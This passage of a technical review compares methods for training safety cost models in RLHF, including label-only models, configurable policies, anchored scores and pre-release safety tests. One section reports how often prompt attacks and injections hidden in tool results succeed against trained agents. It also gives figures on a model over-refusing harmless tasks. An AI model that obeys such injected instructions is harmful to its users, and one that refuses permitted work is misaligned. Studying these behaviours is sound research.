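| S4 | +1 | **+0.5** | **−1** |
| U | +2 | +2.5 | +4 |

If each label counts once, S4 moves to the wrong side of the line, as Pandit and colleagues predict, and more safe responses would make the push stronger. But the loss Dai and colleagues published includes both responses' labels in every comparison. S4 takes part in four comparisons, so its label counts four times and its cost falls. With any number of responses, if everything starts at zero, the label included with each comparison a safe response wins exactly cancels the effect of that comparison, so no safe response's cost can rise on the first step.

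Even when each label counts once, the problem is temporary. If every step changes each cost by the full amount of the push, the cost of S4 is 0.50 after one step, 0.19 after two, about zero after three and −0.15 after four. The comparisons have less effect as the gaps between the responses widen, while the label keeps lowering S4's cost as long as S4 is near or above the line.

The comparisons and labels here don't contradict each other. Costs of −4, −3, −2, −1 and +1 satisfy all ten comparisons and all five labels, and multiplying these costs by a large enough number brings the loss as close to zero as we like. A lasting conflict must have another cause, such as wrong answers, a network that can't represent the right scores, or training that stops too early.

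Pandit and colleagues do give a worked example in which the conflict lasts, but it depends on two assumptions. It has a very safe response with a cost fixed at −0.9 and a slightly more harmful one, also safe, with a cost of C₂. The loss contains N comparisons between these two and K labels for the second:

loss = −N log σ(C₂ + 0.9) − K log σ(−C₂)

With five responses, N is 10 and K is 5. The loss is lowest when C₂ is about 0.1, which is just on the unsafe side.

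The first assumption is that the other cost is fixed. If it could fall to −10, then C₂ could be −5 and satisfy both the comparisons and the labels. The second is that there are twice as many comparisons as labels. If each comparison comes with a label, as in the printed loss, the best value of C₂ is −0.45, which is safe even with the other cost fixed. The example also uses all ten comparisons on the same two responses, whereas the ten possible pairs among five different responses would include only one comparison between those two.

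In another example, they calculate a loss of 12.2 for a pair that the cost model scores correctly. But they enter the safe response as the more harmful one, reversing the order used in the original method. With the correct order, the loss is about 0.44.

So the structural argument fails, but the outcome it predicts could still occur. Crowdworkers sometimes rank a safe response as more harmful than an unsafe one, and such a comparison can put the safe response on the unsafe side of the limit, no matter how many times the labels are counted. If a cost model misorders a quarter of its test pairs, its data probably contain a good deal of noise.

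### What labels alone achieved

Pandit and colleagues trained a cost model on the same data as the original cost model, but used only the labels and not the comparisons. They tested both models on 1,000 responses, of which 466 were safe and 534 were unsafe. The original called 422 of the safe responses unsafe, while the label-only model did so for 22. The original missed none of the unsafe responses, and the label-only model missed eight.

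These figures are hard to reconcile with the 85% to 96% accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured. A misplaced zero could explain part of this pattern, but not all of it. Every response that the original model called safe here was safe, so moving the cutoff up might have corrected most of its mistakes. But on responses to 1,000 other prompts, the original model called only 94 safe, and an expert agreed with 86 of those (91%). The label-only model called 786 safe, and the expert again agreed with 91%. If the original model were merely too strict, it should have been right more often about the few responses it accepted.

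Some of its errors seem to come from a confound instead. It assigned a high cost to advice to call a locksmith, apparently because the advice mentioned picking a lock. The label-only model also used a newer base model already tuned for chat, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dropping comparisons.

The main system used a different set of 2,500 labelled examples, many of which contain alarming words in harmless contexts. It also replaced the adjustable λ with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is over the limit. People judged the responses of language models trained with each combination:

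| Cost model | Training method | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Adjustable λ | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Original | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| Label-only | Adjustable λ | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| Label-only | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Each change helped, and the two together helped far more than either did alone. But the new cost model came with new data and a new base model, so the table can't show how much the labels alone contributed. The test prompts also came from the same collection as the training examples.

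The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem about the fixed penalty. If rewards run from 0 to 10 and the penalty weight is at least 100, the best possible model exceeds the limit on average cost by at most 0.1. Pandit and colleagues state that this bound applies to the average cost, not to each response. In their experiments, a weight of 30 was enough to move every response into the region the cost model classified as safe, but helpfulness dropped sharply.

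Their cost model does have an advantage that doesn't depend on the swamping argument. Its output is a probability between 0 and 1, so the average cost estimates the share of harmful responses. Very safe responses then offset a very harmful one less, because no cost can fall below zero. A developer could get the same benefit from a model trained on both kinds of judgement by averaging σ(C) instead of C.

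Dai and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about labels. When they used a safety classifier's output as the cost, harmlessness improved much less than with their combined model, probably because a language model can't learn from a classifier's output that one harmful answer is better than another. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't represent degrees of harm. The two teams used different data, base models and judges, and neither ran an experiment that changed only the comparisons.

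### Strict rules and lenient rules

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of whether comparisons interfere with labels. Its model takes a written safety policy as input along with the conversation, so a film studio and a language school can set different limits. The model learns from labels and from pairs that have the same conversation but different policies. For example, if one policy forbids all violent content and the other forbids only the most graphic kinds, the model should rate the response as less safe under the stricter policy.

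Such a pair holds the prompt and the response's length and style constant, so they can't confound the comparison. It is harder to ensure that one policy really is stricter, because a language model wrote the policies and its "stricter" versions sometimes flagged fewer responses. Jiang and colleagues kept a pair only if they could be statistically confident that the strict policy flagged more than 95% of the responses the lenient one flagged. When they checked 100 of the remaining pairs by hand, 85% had the intended order.

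Adding the severity pairs had these effects:

| Measure | Test data | Without severity pairs | With severity pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict and lenient policies ordered correctly | BeaverTails | 58.3% | 76.2% |
| Responses ordered correctly by safety | Safe RLHF | 66.1% | 76.6% |
| Classification (F1) | BeaverTails | 0.898 | 0.910 |
| Classification (F1) | CoSApien | 0.824 | 0.815 |
| Calibration error | BeaverTails | 0.056 | 0.049 |
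| Calibration error | CoSApien | 0.141 | 0.123 |

The calibration error measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the actual frequencies. The comparisons greatly improved the ordering, slightly improved the calibration and hardly affected the classification. They clearly didn't overwhelm the labels here, but there were more labels than comparisons, roughly 380,000 against 280,000, so the result doesn't show what happens when comparisons outnumber labels.

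The written policy only partly controls the limit. Under a strict policy, the full model flagged 84.3% of the responses that broke a particular rule. Replacing that rule with one allowing such content lowered the rate by 70.8 percentage points, but deleting it lowered the rate by only 12.5 points, so the model mostly kept to the limit it had learned in training.

Jiang and colleagues then trained a language model for several policies by multiplying the safety score by a helpfulness score and maximising the product. With their online training method, the combined result was the best of those they tested for all five policies. Yet under every policy, the responses were less safe than those from models trained with a general-purpose Llama model as the safety judge. For the language-learning policy, safety was 0.83, compared with 0.93 for the Llama-trained model, while helpfulness was 4.7, compared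 with 3.0. The Llama-trained models may have been too cautious, as the researchers suggest, but maximising a product, unlike setting a limit, always allows extra helpfulness to make up for lower safety.

### Two anchors instead of one

A single borderline response fixes the zero, but the unit still comes from the Bradley–Terry model's assumption about how often judges disagree. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Following Thurstone, its model gives each response an average score, r, and a spread, s, which is larger when people disagree more about it. Like the zero, the unit then can't be determined from comparisons alone, because doubling every average and every spread changes no prediction.

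They prove that two thresholds are enough to fix both. Let τ₁ be the lower threshold and τ₂ the higher one, and suppose we know the share of judgements that put a response above each. Converting these shares into standard deviations on the normal curve gives z₁ and z₂. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)  and  r = τ₁ + s·z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 2 for "good". If 84% of judgements put a response above 0 and 16% put it above 2, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so the average and the spread are both 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the average is still 1 but the spread is 2. A comparison-only model can't reliably distinguish a mediocre response from a controversial one. This difference matters for safety because more people would consider the controversial response unacceptable.

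In tests on four datasets, the anchors usually improved accuracy. Models trained on one dataset, MultiPref, ordered 78% to 82% of pairs correctly on a standard benchmark with anchors, compared with 72% to 76% without. On a second benchmark, the same anchored models did slightly worse than a plain Bradley–Terry model. Anchor judgements for half the responses worked nearly as well as judgements for all of them. When Fang and colleagues used the score to pick the best of several responses, lowering the scores of responses with a large spread helped. This in effect avoids responses that some people would dislike.

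But these anchors don't define a safety limit. They came from another reward model or from language models acting as judges, and they concern general quality. The researchers set the thresholds at fixed percentiles of the scores, so "bad" means "near the bottom of this collection". Part of the gain in accuracy may also come from information from the judging models that the models without anchors never received. To set a safety limit this way, people would have to decide what the two thresholds mean and judge at least some of the responses against them.

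### Testing the limit before release

A model can meet a limit during training and still exceed it afterwards. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test that can reject the trained model. Training itself uses a deliberately pessimistic limit, which adds a margin to the average cost. The researchers then run the finished model on prompts they had held back and calculate an upper bound on its true average cost:

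upper bound = average cost + t × (standard deviation) / √m

Here m is the number of test prompts, and t depends on the confidence required (about 1.28 for 90%). If the bound exceeds the limit, the procedure returns no model.

Suppose the limit is zero, the average cost is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 4. With 4,000 test prompts, the bound is −0.02 and the model passes. With 1,000 prompts, the bound is +0.06 and the same model fails, because there is too little evidence that it is safe.

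In 30 trials with a small Qwen model, the procedure never returned a model that exceeded the limit. If the procedure failed 10% of the time, the most that the method allows, 30 successes in a row would have only a 4% chance. But all 30 models passed the final test, so these trials don't show whether the test would catch one that exceeded the limit. In single trials with a Llama model, the pessimistic training met stricter limits of −9 and −12, but training with the original limit did not. The guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, and Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may rephrase requests to evade detection.

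The more basic weakness is in the cost model. Chittepu and colleagues removed Dai and colleagues' label terms and trained the model on comparisons alone, but they still set the limit at zero. Comparisons alone give zero no meaning, so if another training run happened to add 5 to every cost, the same language model would fail the test. The statistics are sound, but they guarantee only that a learned number stays below an arbitrary point.

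Restoring the labels would correct this. Alternatively, people could label the responses in the final test, so that stage wouldn't need a cost model. If they found no harmful responses among 300, the developer could be 95% confident that the true share is below 1%, provided that the labels are right and the prompts are typical. This limit covers only how often harm occurs. It requires no assumption about how much worse a serious harm is than a mild one, so it would treat the two alike.

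### Ranking an agent's actions

When developers only need a model to behave more safely than before, knowing which of two behaviors is safer may be enough, and comparisons can work better than ratings. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, which are language models that use tools such as email or file access to carry out tasks in several steps. The agent in the study makes a plan, may check whether the plan is safe, and then acts or refuses.

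The agent made four attempts at each training task. A language model compared every pair of attempts and chose the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt earned 1 point for each win and half a point for each tie, up to a maximum of 3. In an alternative version, the language model scored each attempt separately.

| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | Single scores | Paired comparisons |
|---|---|---|
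| Refused harmful tasks | 79% | 87% |
| Harm score on harmful tasks | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Attacks in the user's prompt that succeeded | 51% | 42% |
| Attacks hidden in tool results that succeeded | 44% | 33% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 89% | 84% |

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. One agent may refuse a malicious instruction immediately, while another follows it for several steps and stops just before entering a password. Because both eventually stop, a judge may give them similar scores when rating them separately, but the gap in timing is obvious when it compares them side by side. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model, and the agent trained on comparisons also completed fewer harmless tasks.

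The reward ranks the four attempts but sets no safety limit. If all four are harmful, the least harmful one can still earn 3 points, the same as the best of four harmless attempts. This can matter in practice. Before training, another model, Phi-4, was very cautious and refused 43% of harmless tasks. Training reduced that to 19%, but it also reduced refusals of harmful tasks from 94% to 88%, and more attacks succeeded. Many developers would accept that exchange, but the reward would not have enforced a requirement to keep refusals of harmful tasks above 90%.

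### Adding safety to another goal

A developer may also want to learn what is safe from one set of tasks and apply that knowledge to new ones. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) consider people who want different things from an agent but object to the same dangers. For example, some want a simulated robot to run fast and others want it to stand still, but nobody wants it to enter a forbidden area.

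They prove that comparisons from such a crowd can separate safe behaviour from unsafe behaviour without any safety labels. Suppose each recording lasts L steps, a person's own goals are worth at most r points per step in either direction, and every unsafe step costs K points. If

K > 2Lr

then everyone prefers any completely safe recording to any recording with an unsafe step. With 50 steps and at most 1 point per step, K has to be more than 100. Given unlimited comparisons, a single learned score then puts every safe recording above every unsafe one.

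The limit therefore falls in a gap somewhere in the ranking, but the comparisons don't show where. Binary search could find it with a few labels. The condition is also demanding, because it rules out anyone who would accept a small risk for a large benefit.

Even a score that orders everything correctly is awkward to add to the reward for a new task. The developer has to choose a weight:

combined reward = (1 − ω) × task reward + ω × learned score

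If the weight ω is too small, the agent ignores safety, and if it is too large, the agent pursues whatever else the crowd wanted. Lin and Brown found that results depended heavily on ω. The problem was worse when one group supplied most of the data. In one test, people who wanted the robot to stand still contributed ten times as many comparisons as the others, and the learned score strongly favoured standing still as well as staying safe.

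Their solution avoids adding scores. They use the comparisons to train a set of skills, each of which reflects what some of the people wanted and, if training succeeds, avoids what they all considered dangerous. For a new task, a second model learns only which skill to use at each moment and is rewarded only for completing the task. In simulated safety tasks, agents trained this way committed far fewer violations than agents trained on the task reward alone, and performed about as well as agents trained with the true safety signal. The developer doesn't have to put a number on harm, but also has no score to check against a limit, so the agent is only as safe as the skills it can choose from.
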